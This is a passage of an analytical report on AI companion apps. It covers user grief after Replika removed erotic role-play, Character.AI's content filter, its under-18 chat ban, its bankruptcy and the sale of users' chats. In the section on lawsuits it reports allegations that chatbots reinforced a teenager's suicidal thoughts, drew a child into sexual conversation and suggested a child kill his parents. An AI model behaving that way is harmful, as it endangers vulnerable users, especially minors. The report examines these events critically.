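Mourning rose by about 42 points when a companion turned cold and the old version was unavailable. The option to go back reduced mourning by 12 points, which helped but left most of the effect. Even with that option, participants who read about a cold companion rated it 70 out of 100 for having become someone else, compared with 23 for an unchanged companion. Those who read about an unchanged companion mourned slightly more when they could go back, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden difference. De Freitas and colleagues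 conclude that companies should let users return to earlier versions, but that avoiding such changes would be better.

The second experiment shows that an update can upset people even when they accept that it has made the app more capable. Participants in both improvement groups agreed that the app had become more capable. A company that judges updates only by technical quality could easily miss the harm.

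Participants in these experiments read a survey paragraph about a changed companion and did not live with one. Neither a score of 51 on a mourning scale nor a Reddit post is a diagnosis. The samples were also quite different from the people affected in 2023. In the first experiment, 55% saw their companion as a friend and 77% had no subscription. The findings are therefore more likely to apply beyond Replika's most devoted users, but the update participants imagined made the companion colder in general and did not mention sex.

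An additional experiment in the paper's appendix included the removal of erotic role-play (ERP). Participants thought a companion's identity changed more when it lost ERP or turned cold than when it lost its facial expressions. So the experiments support the claim that removing ERP can make a companion seem like someone else, but they do not show how often this happened in February 2023 or how long any distress lasted.

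### Identity discontinuity and simpler explanations

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, a user's perception that a changed companion is no longer the same individual. They build on research into how people judge whether someone has become a different person. In one study, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine a pill that changed one part of someone's mind. Participants were most likely to think the person had become someone else if the pill changed the person's morality, followed by personality and then memories. The traits that matter most to these judgments tend to be those that affect how a person treats others.

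If a companion suddenly stops returning a user's affection, the user may conclude that the original companion has gone, even though its name, avatar and chat history remain. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to ambiguous loss, the grief people feel when a partner with dementia is physically present but psychologically absent. Such a loss may be hard to get over because it has no clear moment and no ritual to mark it.

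Users talked this way. McCarroll told Tong, "The person I knew is gone." *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of the field, describes a survey by the same team shortly after the removal. Users who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. But the researchers surveyed users while Replika's forums were at their most negative ever, and users who were very upset for some other reason may also have been readier to agree that their companion had become someone else.

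Money clearly mattered to many users, who may have been angry at losing something they had paid for. A subscription cost about $70 a year or $300 for life, and lifetime subscribers could not respond by declining to renew. After the removal, 321 posts mentioned refunds, five times as many as contained the mental health phrases. But anger over money does not explain the 40 of 100 sad posts that described the loss of a companion, or the high mourning scores in an experiment where most participants paid nothing. Users of the free version, who had no ERP to lose, also wrote that their Replika's personality had changed. Another possible explanation for this is that some companions became worse at conversation, because Luka was changing its language model and fixing bugs in its filters during the same weeks.

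Rejection is a more serious alternative to the identity explanation. A person whose partner suddenly turns them down can be badly hurt without believing that the partner has become someone else. The first experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because its cold companion "rejects your attempts to hang out". The researchers found that ratings of changed identity statistically accounted for much of the effect on mourning, but participants gave both ratings on the same page, within moments of each other. The result could mean that the perceived change in identity caused the grief, or that participants who felt hurt expressed it by saying the companion's identity had changed.

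The second experiment is a better test, and its results only partly support identity discontinuity as the explanation. When the companion became better at language, its rating for having become someone else rose by 27 points, but mourning rose by only 8. When it also loved hundreds of other people, the identity rating was a further 12 points higher and mourning a further 19. If people mourned the change of identity, the first step should have produced most of the mourning. Instead, people seem to grieve when a change damages the relationship, and a new identity without such damage seems to bother them much less. De Freitas and colleagues make a similar point when they write that what matters is whether users see a change as harming the social relationship.

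Sexual rejection cannot fully explain how Replika users reacted, because ChatGPT users reacted in similar terms to GPT-5. According to Boles, users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The ChatGPT update made the model colder and less flattering, but was not about sex. A colder chatbot can still feel rejecting, so the comparison counts against a purely sexual explanation but not against rejection more generally.

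The ChatGPT case also bears on whether Replika users were angry mainly at Luka's silence. OpenAI had publicised GPT-5 in advance, and the negative share on its forum still rose by 13 points, so notice evidently does not prevent a bad reaction. The rise on the Replika forum was larger, at 25 points, and silence may have contributed to that. But Replika's users were also more likely to be in a romantic relationship with the chatbot, and losing ERP was a more abrupt change than a cooler tone, so the two cases can't show how much a warning would have helped.

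A decisive experiment would compare a companion that stayed equally affectionate while its personality changed beyond recognition with a familiar companion that had begun to refuse. None of the main studies did this. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, a theoretical paper about companion robots, Ru (2026) proposes a similar test, which would hold familiarity, attachment and overall similarity roughly constant and vary only whether an update altered the features that users associate most strongly with that individual robot. If this made no difference to whether users thought it was the same companion, the result would count against Ru's theory. Ru adds that no experiment cited in the paper tests the full mechanism directly.

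On current evidence, identity discontinuity is a good description of many users' experience of the removal and a plausible part of the cause of their distress. There is much stronger evidence for the broader claim that making a companion colder causes distress even when the user has lost no paid feature. That claim is also more useful to a company planning a filter, because a warm refusal might do less damage than "let's change the subject", although the studies did not test different wordings.

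### Refunds, departures and moves to rivals

None of this establishes that users left. Most of the evidence on departures is stated intentions, the weakest grade. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 before the removal to 321 after it, which shows that many people were thinking about getting their money back, but not how many refunds Luka paid. The people posting could have been asking for a refund, advising others on how to get one, or complaining that Luka had refused.

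The scale is also hard to judge. Replika told Tong that it had 2 million users, including 250,000 paying subscribers. If each of the 321 posts came from a different subscriber, the posters would make up about 0.13% of subscribers. The number of refund requests could be much higher, because most customers who want their money back have no reason to post about it on Reddit.

PC Gamer reported that some users were looking for alternatives and that a surge of one-star reviews on Google Play had lowered Replika's rating to 3.3 in the reporter's region and apparently to 2.6 in Sweden. But people can post a one-star review and keep using an app, and some users clearly felt unable to quit. One user, who called the companion a "brain damaged husk", apologised to it for being too selfish, too weak or too much in love to delete it.

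*After the lights go out*, a study of Chinese social media posts about the shutdown of an AI agent, cites earlier research on how Replika users responded to changes on the platform. Some adapted, some explored, and some tried to rebuild the relationship, including by moving to other services. This establishes that some users moved from Replika, but the paper gives no numbers and refers to platform changes in general, so it cannot show how many left because of the removal of ERP.

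Traffic data would be stronger evidence, but Character.AI's growth in this period doesn't show that Replika's users moved there because Luka removed ERP. Character.AI had 65 million visits in January 2023, up from fewer than 10,000 several months earlier, but this growth came before the removal. Character.AI was also not an obvious alternative for people who wanted ERP. Tong also reported that it had recently removed pornographic content, although the company said it had never supported any.

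Replika's own totals are also little help in measuring how many users left. Tong's story gives a single count of 2 million users, from March 2023. The 2024 working paper gives an undated figure of over 2 million active users. Because one figure is for users and the other for active users, their similarity does not show that Replika kept its customers. To measure departures, a researcher would need weekly figures for cancellations and active users from January until well after the restoration on 24 March. A comparison of yearly totals would miss anyone who cancelled in February and came back when Luka restored their companion.

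## Character.AI's filter and the users who objected to it

Unlike Luka, Character.AI never officially offered erotic role-play, so its users lost no advertised feature. In mid-2024 a spokesperson said pornographic content "won't be supported at any point in the future", according to 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*. Users objected to a filter that changed with little explanation, on an app where most of the popular characters were romantic.

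ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, archived the sexual content clause of Character.AI's guidelines on 11 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content*, the clause requires users to "keep things appropriate" and bans pornographic content, nudity, illegal material, grooming and sexual extortion. It does not define pornographic content in a text conversation or mention kissing, flirting or romance, so anyone relying on it had to work out the limits from what the filter blocked.

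Meanwhile, CNN (2025) found that the app listed romantic partners alongside language tutors and Disney characters, and that one character's description of itself included the word "sensual".

### How the filter changed between 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, Character.AI users began reporting that their characters had become curt, forgetful and unresponsive to romantic role-play. One 28-year-old woman, who wasn't looking for explicit content, told 404 Media that her characters had started repeating themselves and seemed interchangeable. Another user, who said they didn't use the app for sex, complained that the filter kept interrupting and that a character from a fighting game would no longer fight. The company denied making major changes but said that some users might have been in a test of new features.

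These users were annoyed but did not describe the grief seen among Replika users. When the reporter asked whether the changes had caused distress, one user said the filter was just boring and that they sometimes closed the app when it kept appearing. The 28-year-old said she had other hobbies, though she could see how it might hurt someone else. Two people are too few to generalise from, but a person who moves between many characters probably loses less to a filter than someone who has spent three years with one companion.

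Later that year, three families sued Character.AI. The first suit came from a Florida mother who alleged that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after an inappropriate relationship with its chatbots. The company then changed the model it used for under-18s to make them less likely to see suggestive content. It still relied on the birth date users gave, CNN reported, so a teenager who entered a false one got the adult version.

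Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, sided with the adults who objected to the filter. He told users that the app too often filtered "things that are perfectly harmless" and promised to make the filter "less overbearing". He gave the example of a vampire story in which the filter might block a mention of blood, so the problem was not limited to sexual content. RoboRhythms' *Character AI’s August 2025 Update Adds PipSqueak, Filter Tweaks, and New Tools* (2025) lists changes to the filter, which users had nicknamed "Bob", as well as a new language model called PipSqueak and the first steps towards advertising. According to TechIssuesToday, not everyone got PipSqueak at first. Users who compared their experiences of the new filter could therefore have been using different models.

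The filter also blocked messages from users. In May 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a notice that a user's message "may not meet our community guidelines" and had not been sent. Character.AI's users may have seemed less hurt than Replika's partly because this notice, unlike Replika's refusals, did not come from the companion.

Character.AI still banned pornographic content for adults at that point, seven months after Fortune (2025) reported that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. So protecting minors was probably not the company's only reason for banning pornographic content, unless it doubted that its age checks would keep minors out.

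### What people built on the app

The best evidence of what users wanted comes from the characters they created. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* is based on the text that creators wrote for 5,761,412 characters, collected between April and August 2025. It analyses 2,468 of these characters in detail: 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000. The typical popular character had exchanged about 29 million messages with users, and the typical randomly sampled one about 800.

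| What the creator's text set up | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as possessiveness | 18% | 9% |
| A clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |

The researchers defined intimacy broadly, counting characters such as a husband, a secret crush or anyone whose "flirty" personality made romance likely. The 63% therefore measures romantic premises, and the share involving explicit sex would be smaller. It also reflects only what creators intended, since the researchers did not see any conversations. But an earlier study that used a quite different method found a similar share, with romantic or intimate role-play in 68% of donated Character.AI chat sessions. Together, the two findings suggest that romance was the main use of the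 app.

Among popular characters with a stated gender, 87% of descriptions included a man. He was often the user's boss, a celebrity or a mafia leader, and usually had more power than the user. The typical romance was therefore unlike the "AI girlfriend" described in the press. The researchers compare these stories to popular romantic fiction and fan fiction, where such plots are common. They argue that laws designed around a lasting artificial partner could miss this use, which consists of shorter scenes with many characters.

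The researchers found that Character.AI also screened creators' descriptions of their characters, using a basic list of forbidden words. One character described as a paedophile got through and was still on the site several months after the researchers reported it.

### Why one filter drew two opposite complaints

The same researchers read 2,078 posts from seven Reddit forums. Some users complained of unwanted sexual content, and many more complained of too little. The paper gives no count for either group, and the sample could not give reliable proportions because the researchers sought out posts about "addiction", which make up 830 of the total.

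People in the smaller group said characters turned romantic or sexual too easily. For some, this spoiled the story. One user wanted a character to fall in love gradually, but it proposed marriage after a single compliment. Others found it disturbing, particularly when a character flirted during a story about a family. One person posted a screenshot of a character describing sexual coercion and warned other survivors of assault not to read it.

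The larger group complained that the filter cut replies off partway, often at the climax of a scene. One user said it had begun to block cuddling and kissing. Another found it inconsistent that characters could still say degrading things about people's gender or disabilities. Many also blamed the filter for duller writing, and some shared ways to bypass it.

Both groups could be right about the same filter, because it scores how explicit a reply is, which is a separate matter from whether the user wants it. There are four possible results for an adult:

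| The character's reply | The user wants it | The user does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild enough to pass | The story continues | Unwanted romance gets through |
| Explicit enough to block | The filter interrupts a welcome scene | The filter protects the user |

A stricter threshold moves replies from the top row to the bottom, which helps users who don't want advances and frustrates those who do. Some unwanted advances would pass at almost any setting. A marriage proposal, for example, contains nothing explicit, so a sexual content filter isn't meant to block it, even when it is unwelcome. Filters also make mistakes, so some explicit replies get through, including ones that distress users.

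A minor's wishes should not decide the matter in the same way, since a filter meant to protect children has to block explicit replies even when the child wants them. This is a good argument for a strict filter on Character.AI, which evidently had many young users. A fifth of its popular characters had a school setting, and many people who worried about overusing the app mentioned classes, homework or tests.

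For adults, the researchers suggest letting users hide characters meant for intimacy, or adding tags and content warnings like those on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. Either would give the system some information about what a user wants. But warnings are easy to overlook, and nobody can label replies in advance because the language model writes each one during the chat. The researchers did not test these ideas. The forum posts they studied end in late 2024, before Anand's changes, so they cannot show whether a looser filter satisfied anyone.

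The researchers add that users may turn to less regulated platforms if Character.AI restricts its characters heavily. That is a reasonable guess, but they give no figures for users who moved. One user they quote got bored with a favourite character who had become passive and forgetful, and now drifted between social media apps instead.

### From 1.38 million Reddit posts to 3,292

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) covers complaints over a longer period and across several apps. The researchers downloaded every post from March 2017 to August 2025 in 60 Reddit forums related to AI companions. Most of these posts were not about the writer's own relationship, so the researchers had to find the ones that were.

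| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| All posts from the 60 forums | 1,383,641 |
| After removing empty, very short and largely non-English posts | 1,199,149 |
| Posts with wording typical of people describing their own AI romance | 14,904 |
| Posts with a clear first-person statement of such a relationship | 3,383 |
| After dropping one group of posts with no common subject | 3,292 |

To find typical wording, they first used strict keyword searches to pick out 709 posts. They read 142 of these and found all of them relevant. Software then extracted common patterns from the 709 and searched the larger collection for similar language. For the next stage, a post had to contain a phrase such as "my AI partner" or "I talk to" within 80 characters of a term for a companion.

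This procedure makes it likely that the remaining posts are about the writers' own AI relationships. But it discarded 99.8% of the original posts, including 10,540 that probably described a relationship less clearly. A post that said only "the filter is ruining this app" would have been excluded.

The researchers used software to sort the posts into topics, read a sample from each, and grouped the topics into five themes. They also estimated how the odds of a post belonging to each theme changed from year to year.

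| Theme | Posts | Share | Change in odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical issues | 1,022 | 31.0% | +19% |
| Platform governance | 847 | 25.7% | +36% |
| Risky or unwanted chatbot behaviour | 665 | 20.2% | −41% |
| Users' behaviour and personal consequences | 558 | 17.0% | +20% |
| Happy intimate relationships | 200 | 6.1% | −30% |

Platform governance, the company's rules and how it enforces them, was the fastest-growing theme. It accounts for a quarter of the posts, but it covers deleted characters, unpopular updates, and differences between free and paid versions as well as sexual content filters. Complaints about filters and policies account for 169 posts, or 5.1% of the total, and another 89 concern censorship and the platforms' future. These counts may miss some relevant posts because each post was assigned only one topic, so a complaint that an update had made a companion less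 romantic might count as a technical issue.

Some users felt the filter had taken away comfort as well as sex. One wrote that they used Character.AI to vent, and that the filter now treated even comforting them as a violation. Others complained about sexual behaviour they didn't want. One user, whose character had become sexually coercive, asked whether the word "possessive" in its list of traits was the cause. If so, the creator's description was encouraging behaviour that the filter would then need to block.

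The shift in topics over time is harder to interpret because the mix of forums changed. Five forums supplied 93.6% of the posts: two about Replika, the main Character.AI forum, and two whose names refer to explicit content or to having no filter. (The paper's text lists a different fifth forum, but its table shows only two posts from that one.) More than half of the posts came from the Replika forums. In 2017 the data came from a single Replika forum, and posts from the Character.AI forum began in October 2022. The estimates account for the year but not the forum, so part of the apparent change could come from different people joining the discussion.

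Even if the shift is real, it concerns shares of posts, so happy relationships could have become more numerous while complaints grew faster. Because more than 90% of the writers posted only once, the trend does not show that individual users went from contentment to frustration. It is, however, consistent with the restrictions that both Replika and Character.AI placed on sexual content during the period.

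### Requests for alternatives and reports of leaving

Alternative apps were the main topic of 123 of the posts. According to Chang and colleagues, people who recommended one mostly did so because it had looser moderation and allowed more erotic content. This is decent evidence that the filter was a common motive for looking elsewhere, but it was not the only one. The researchers' sample post on this topic comes from someone who had tried a rival app, Chai, was shocked by the first character there, and wanted a better option. Another user preferred a different app because its avatar reacted when they opened it.

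The researchers report that several writers had already abandoned a particular platform but kept looking for intimacy with AI. A company can remove sexual role-play from its app without ending a user's interest in it. But the paper doesn't say how many people left, and it links their departures to confusing updates and unreachable staff as well as to moderation. Replika users complained most about the staff, so the finding may be based more on Replika than on Character.AI.

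Of the users who posted, 97% did so in only one forum, so the researchers could not follow them to a new app's community. The paper also contains some evidence that users stayed. Many resented the companies' lack of openness, but few thought it reason enough to stop using companion apps.

### The revolt of 2026

By 2026, the filter was one of several complaints users had about Character.AI. *‘Lobotomized’*, a 404 Media article, describes them as more uniformly upset than any online community its reporter had seen. The company had filled the app with advertisements, tightened limits on free use, promoted a video feature over ordinary chat, replaced several popular models with one called PipSqueak 2, and added content restrictions and age verification.

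Much of the anger was about the new model. The company's feedback thread on PipSqueak 2 drew 1,000 comments, nearly all negative, and the most popular one called the model "way over dramatic". None of the comments quoted from the thread mentions the filter. One user told the reporter that the model narrated action but rarely joined in dialogue. People who found the model generic called it "lobotomized", a word Replika users had applied to companions that refused sex.

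Cost was a separate problem from sexual content. The reporter attributes the changes partly to the expense of running AI and partly to regulation. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company called its business unsustainable even without its legal troubles. Advertisements and usage limits are obvious responses to high costs. Replacing the models may have been another, although the company could have had other reasons.

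Any of these changes could make someone leave, and the reason affects where they go. A person who is tired of advertisements might be happy on an equally strict app that has none. Someone who has reached a usage limit could pay instead of leaving. Only those who object to the filter have a particular reason to want an app with fewer sexual restrictions, while an adult who refuses an age check needs an app without one. Several Reddit forums existed in 2026 for finding alternatives to Character.AI or protesting its changes, but membership in them does not show that someone left because of the filter.

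Users may not know the cause themselves, because a stricter filter, a cheaper model or an experiment on some accounts could all produce the same short, bland replies. Character.AI could separate some of the causes using its own records. Free users faced the tighter usage limits, for instance, so if subscribers had left at the same rate, the limits would be an unlikely explanation. It would be more useful to compare departure rates between users who often triggered the filter and similar users who rarely did. The company has published neither comparison.

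Leaving may have been good for some users. One popular post in 2026 was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, most users who worried about how long they spent on the app saw it as harmful, and one who had averaged almost seven hours a day said it had made them lonelier. Others had more to lose by leaving, including a user who rehearsed situations that had once triggered mental health episodes and considered this an important part of their recovery.

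## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, the free-form conversation with AI characters that the app was built around. Until then, the company had tried to protect teenagers with filters and a less suggestive version of its language model. The new rule covered open-ended chat on any subject, from football to romance.

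### Why the company stopped relying on filters

The lawsuits against Character.AI concerned self-harm and violence as well as sexual content. Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who sued in 2024, alleged that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes another suit, brought by two Texas families over children aged 11 and 17. The suit alleged that a chatbot had told one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

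A sexual content filter might have stopped some of the messages in the first case, but it would not have stopped the remarks alleged in the second, which were not sexual. The company could add filters for violence and self-harm, but a child's dependence on a character is harder to prevent this way because it can grow out of messages that are each harmless. Ending open-ended chat deals with all of these problems, provided the company knows which users are children.

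The teen version had not solved that problem, because it relied on the birth date a user entered. Nolan also reports a Bureau of Investigative Journalism test, published in October 2025, in which a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child. This single test cannot show how common such failures were, but users had held more than 3,000 conversations with the character before the company removed it.

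Regulators were also pressing the company. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was examining how chatbots from seven companies affected children, and California had just passed its law on companion chatbots. In the week of the announcement, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Character.AI cited regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in its chats. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, said the ban "wasn't a very hard decision", which is believable given the legal risk of doing nothing.

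The ban could not resolve legal claims over earlier chats. In December 2025, a Virginia family sued over alleged sexual conversations with an 11-year-old (Law360, *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child*, 2025).

### From two hours a day to none

Character.AI phased in the ban. From 29 October, it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and it planned to gradually lower the limit to zero by 25 November. Tom Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the company gave selected "power users" several more weeks, with an hour of chat with characters they already knew, to "help minimize disruption". In a later court filing, the company said the whole process took several months. A comparison of the weeks before and after 25 November would therefore cover two periods in which some teenagers could still chat.

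It is unclear how many teenagers the first limit affected. The same court filing puts average use among all active users at about 120 minutes a day, which would make two hours a serious restriction for many people. But figures from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb, which Tom Jones cites, suggest much lighter use of the website, with 26 visits a month at about 18 minutes each, or roughly 16 minutes a day. Those figures leave out the mobile app, where people may spend most of their time, and neither source separates teenagers from adults.

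In place of open-ended chat, the company promised under-18s other ways to use its characters, including videos, streams and stories. The main replacement was Stories, in which a user sets up a scenario and chooses among options instead of chatting freely. This gives the company more control over what happens. It may suit teenagers who came for the fiction, but it is a poor substitute for those who wanted a confidant.

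The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued Character.AI in January 2026, objected that the company had removed only one feature and left minors with access to others, including Stories. The complaint also accused the app of lacking parental controls and adequate content filtering. Whether Stories is safer than chat depends on how much freedom the format gives users and how well its filters work.

The policy depended on a new age-assurance system, which the company announced the same day, to sort users into age brackets. Garcia called the plan "meaningless without transparency" about how the company would do this. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, had the same objection and also asked how the company would protect users' privacy.

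Errors in the age check matter more under a ban than under a filter. An adult mistaken for a minor gets a tamer companion on an app that applies a stricter filter to teenagers, but under Character.AI's ban they lose open-ended chat until they can prove their age. Teenagers who had given their real birth date were the easiest to identify, so the ban probably affected them first.

### What young users lost

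Reports from the time mostly describe distress. Tom Jones describes a Wall Street Journal article on the anguish some teenagers felt at being separated from their characters. Popular characters included Yor Forger, a loving mother, and Itoshi Rin, a young man described as caring only about football and the user. A teenager could become attached to something like a parent or a boyfriend without any sexual content.

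Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that some users treated the chatbots as friends, therapists, confidants or sexual partners. These uses carry different risks. The ban is meant to end sexual role-play with children, but a lonely teenager who had been confiding in a character might need other support, which a story with fixed choices is unlikely to provide.

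Jain welcomed the ban as a "good first step", but said on the day of the announcement that the company had not addressed the possible psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent. Her clients were suing over that dependence, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of the chats. The four weeks' notice and the extra time for heavy users partly addressed her concern, and were much more than Luka had given Replika's users in 2023. There is no good evidence on whether they reduced the distress.

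Some young users who had tried and failed to stop may have welcomed the ban because it made the decision for them. The worries about overuse in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* suggest that such users existed, but those posts predate the ban, and not all of the writers were under 18.

Press reports of upset teenagers have the opposite bias, because a teenager who lost a cherished character makes a better story than one who switched to another app without much distress. Neither source can show whether distress or relief was more common.

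### Where the teenagers went

A teenager who lost open-ended chat could switch to Stories, stop using AI characters, move to another chatbot, or stay on Character.AI classified as an adult. No available figures show how many teenagers did each.

Similarweb's demographic data exclude under-18s, so they cannot show how many under-18s used Character.AI or where they went after the ban. The data do show that the audience was young, with 52% of Character.AI's US web visitors between August and October 2025 aged 18 to 24, twice ChatGPT's share.

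Total user counts don't show whether the ban drove people away either. The chief executive's court declaration of October 2026 gives about 12 million monthly active users, while a complaint by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania gives "over twenty million". The gap probably reflects different dates or ways of counting rather than users lost to the ban, because a group of state attorneys general also gave the higher figure in a court notice filed one day after the declaration. The declaration also does not make clear whether the 12 million dates from before or after the ban (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

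The attorneys general told the court that users could get round the restriction and that it applied only to minors whom the company had correctly identified. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises their notice but gives no rate of evasion. The claims are plausible, since every age check lets some minors through, but the states were negotiating the terms of a sale and had reason to stress the weaknesses of the existing safeguards.

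Their notice cites company records of more than 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025. Over 2.1 million of these had a declared age under 18, which leaves about 19.5 million others. If an age check wrongly classed 1% of those as minors (an invented rate), 195,000 accounts would lose open-ended chat. The true number could be much smaller, because many accounts were inactive and some of the 19.5 million belonged to minors who had lied about their age.

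These sources don't measure how many teenagers moved to other apps, how many stayed by evading the check, or how many adults lost access by mistake. Character.AI could partly answer the last two questions from its own records. The number of successful appeals would give a minimum for adults wrongly restricted, and checking a random sample of accounts classed as adult would help estimate how many minors the company had missed.

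### The bankruptcy and what the company earned

On 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban, Character.AI's operator filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep running while a court supervises its debts or sale. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It hoped to find a buyer who would keep the app open, and warned that it would otherwise close it.

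The best evidence on whether restrictions ruined the company, as the timing might suggest, is a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, who had replaced Anand as chief executive. The following figures come from that declaration, as reported by Rijo and by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which drew on 404 Media. The monthly averages for 2026 are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

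| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Subscriptions, August 2026 | $2.8 million |
| Advertising, August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| All revenue, August 2026 | $5.3 million |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | about $8–9 million |

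Character.AI spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and staff in 2026, while its monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. It would therefore have lost more than $4 million a month even without other expenses, such as lawyers, age checks and marketing. The shortfall predated the ban. In January 2024, subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million, while computing cost $13.8 million a month that year.

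There is also no sign that the ban made income collapse. Revenue peaked in August 2026, nine months after the ban was due to take full effect. Advertising had grown fivefold since July 2025, and subscriptions were also at their highest level. Income might have grown faster if teenagers had kept chatting. But to cancel out the August loss, they would have had to bring in $8–9 million a month more than they cost to serve, well above what the entire app earned. Because every reply costs money to generate, removing heavy users who paid nothing may have reduced the loss.

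Adams's account also helps explain the duller characters that adults complained about in 2026. He wrote that the company had cut costs by moving to cheaper computing capacity and adapting open-weight models (which anyone can download) instead of developing its own. So at least some of the changes that users might have blamed on a stricter filter were made to save money.

### How far lawsuits and regulation were to blame

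The strongest argument for blaming legal trouble is its effect on investors. Many AI companies lose money and survive on continued investment. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, but by 2026, according to Rijo's account of the declaration, lawsuits and regulators had scared new investors away. With new investment, the company might have had more time to reduce its costs, and computing costs were falling.

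That argument is about the alleged harm to children and the legal response to it, not the ban. The company introduced the ban partly to reduce its legal risk. If the ban made future lawsuits less likely, it may have made the company more attractive to investors, but it could also have made the app seem to have less room to grow. The declaration's figures cannot separate these effects.

Other events also weakened the company. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left for Google with dozens of employees as part of a 2024 deal. Harrison Dupré (2026) puts the deal at $2.7 billion in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Adams wrote that many of the remaining staff later quit because they doubted the company would last.

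Adams had an interest in how the court saw the company's failure, and as a chief executive brought in for the bankruptcy, he had little reason to dwell on bad management. But he made the declaration under oath, and his computing figures reflect badly on the company's own business model. As Koebler notes, the company conceded that it would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. Restrictions may have made its finances somewhat worse or somewhat better, but they did not create the gap between what the app cost and what it earned.

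### The sale of the app and its chats

The court-supervised auction produced two winning bids. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property, but not the app or users' chats. The app, the brand and the AI models would go to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, created in Delaware on 13 November 2026. It had opened the bidding at $10 million, and the judge made Character.AI reveal that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it. Its final bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

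The buyer would also receive users' accounts and chat histories. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed this (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026), but the opening bid depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent from users (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). The company did not plan to email its roughly 163 million current and past users about the bankruptcy because it said this would cost too much. It relied on its blog and the app instead, so someone who had stopped using the app could easily miss the proceedings (Rijo, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, 2026).

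The attorneys general wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before any sale. They pointed out that a long chat history can reveal a person's job, home life and location, so removing the name may not make it anonymous. On 18 November the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed a privacy ombudsman. Two days later the states objected to the proposed sale and asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data from it, along with the models trained on that data.

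Transferring chat histories to a new owner creates a conflict between privacy and continuity. If the history doesn't move with the app, an adult who has spent years with a character may be offered a companion with the same name but no record of their past chats. An adult who confided in a character and left in 2024 gains nothing from the transfer and has lost control over who holds their secrets. Asking each user for consent would serve both groups, but many former users would never answer, and the court would still have to decide what to do with their chats. Current users can already export their data or delete their accounts.

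Character.AI made a concession in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, by promising that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them. How well this protects minors depends on the same age checks as the ban. The states believe that the company misclassified many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025, and the sale would include the chats of anyone it still counts as an adult.

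Deleting chats also does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from them. Bryan Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company trained its models. The company has acknowledged training on people's interactions, and Kentucky alleges that these included minors' personal disclosures. In two earlier cases that Jones cites, the FTC required the weight-loss company WW International and the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. But those were enforcement actions by a regulator, and a bankruptcy judge also has to consider the creditors. Destroying the models could make the app far less valuable and change every companion on it.

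The court has not yet approved either sale. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December. If the main buyer drops out, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, could take over the app.

The future of the under-18 ban is also unsettled. The states warned the court that the current ban is voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it. They want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to use age checks that rely on more than a declared birth date. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", but this is broad enough to leave the rules for teenagers open unless the court or a regulator makes them binding.

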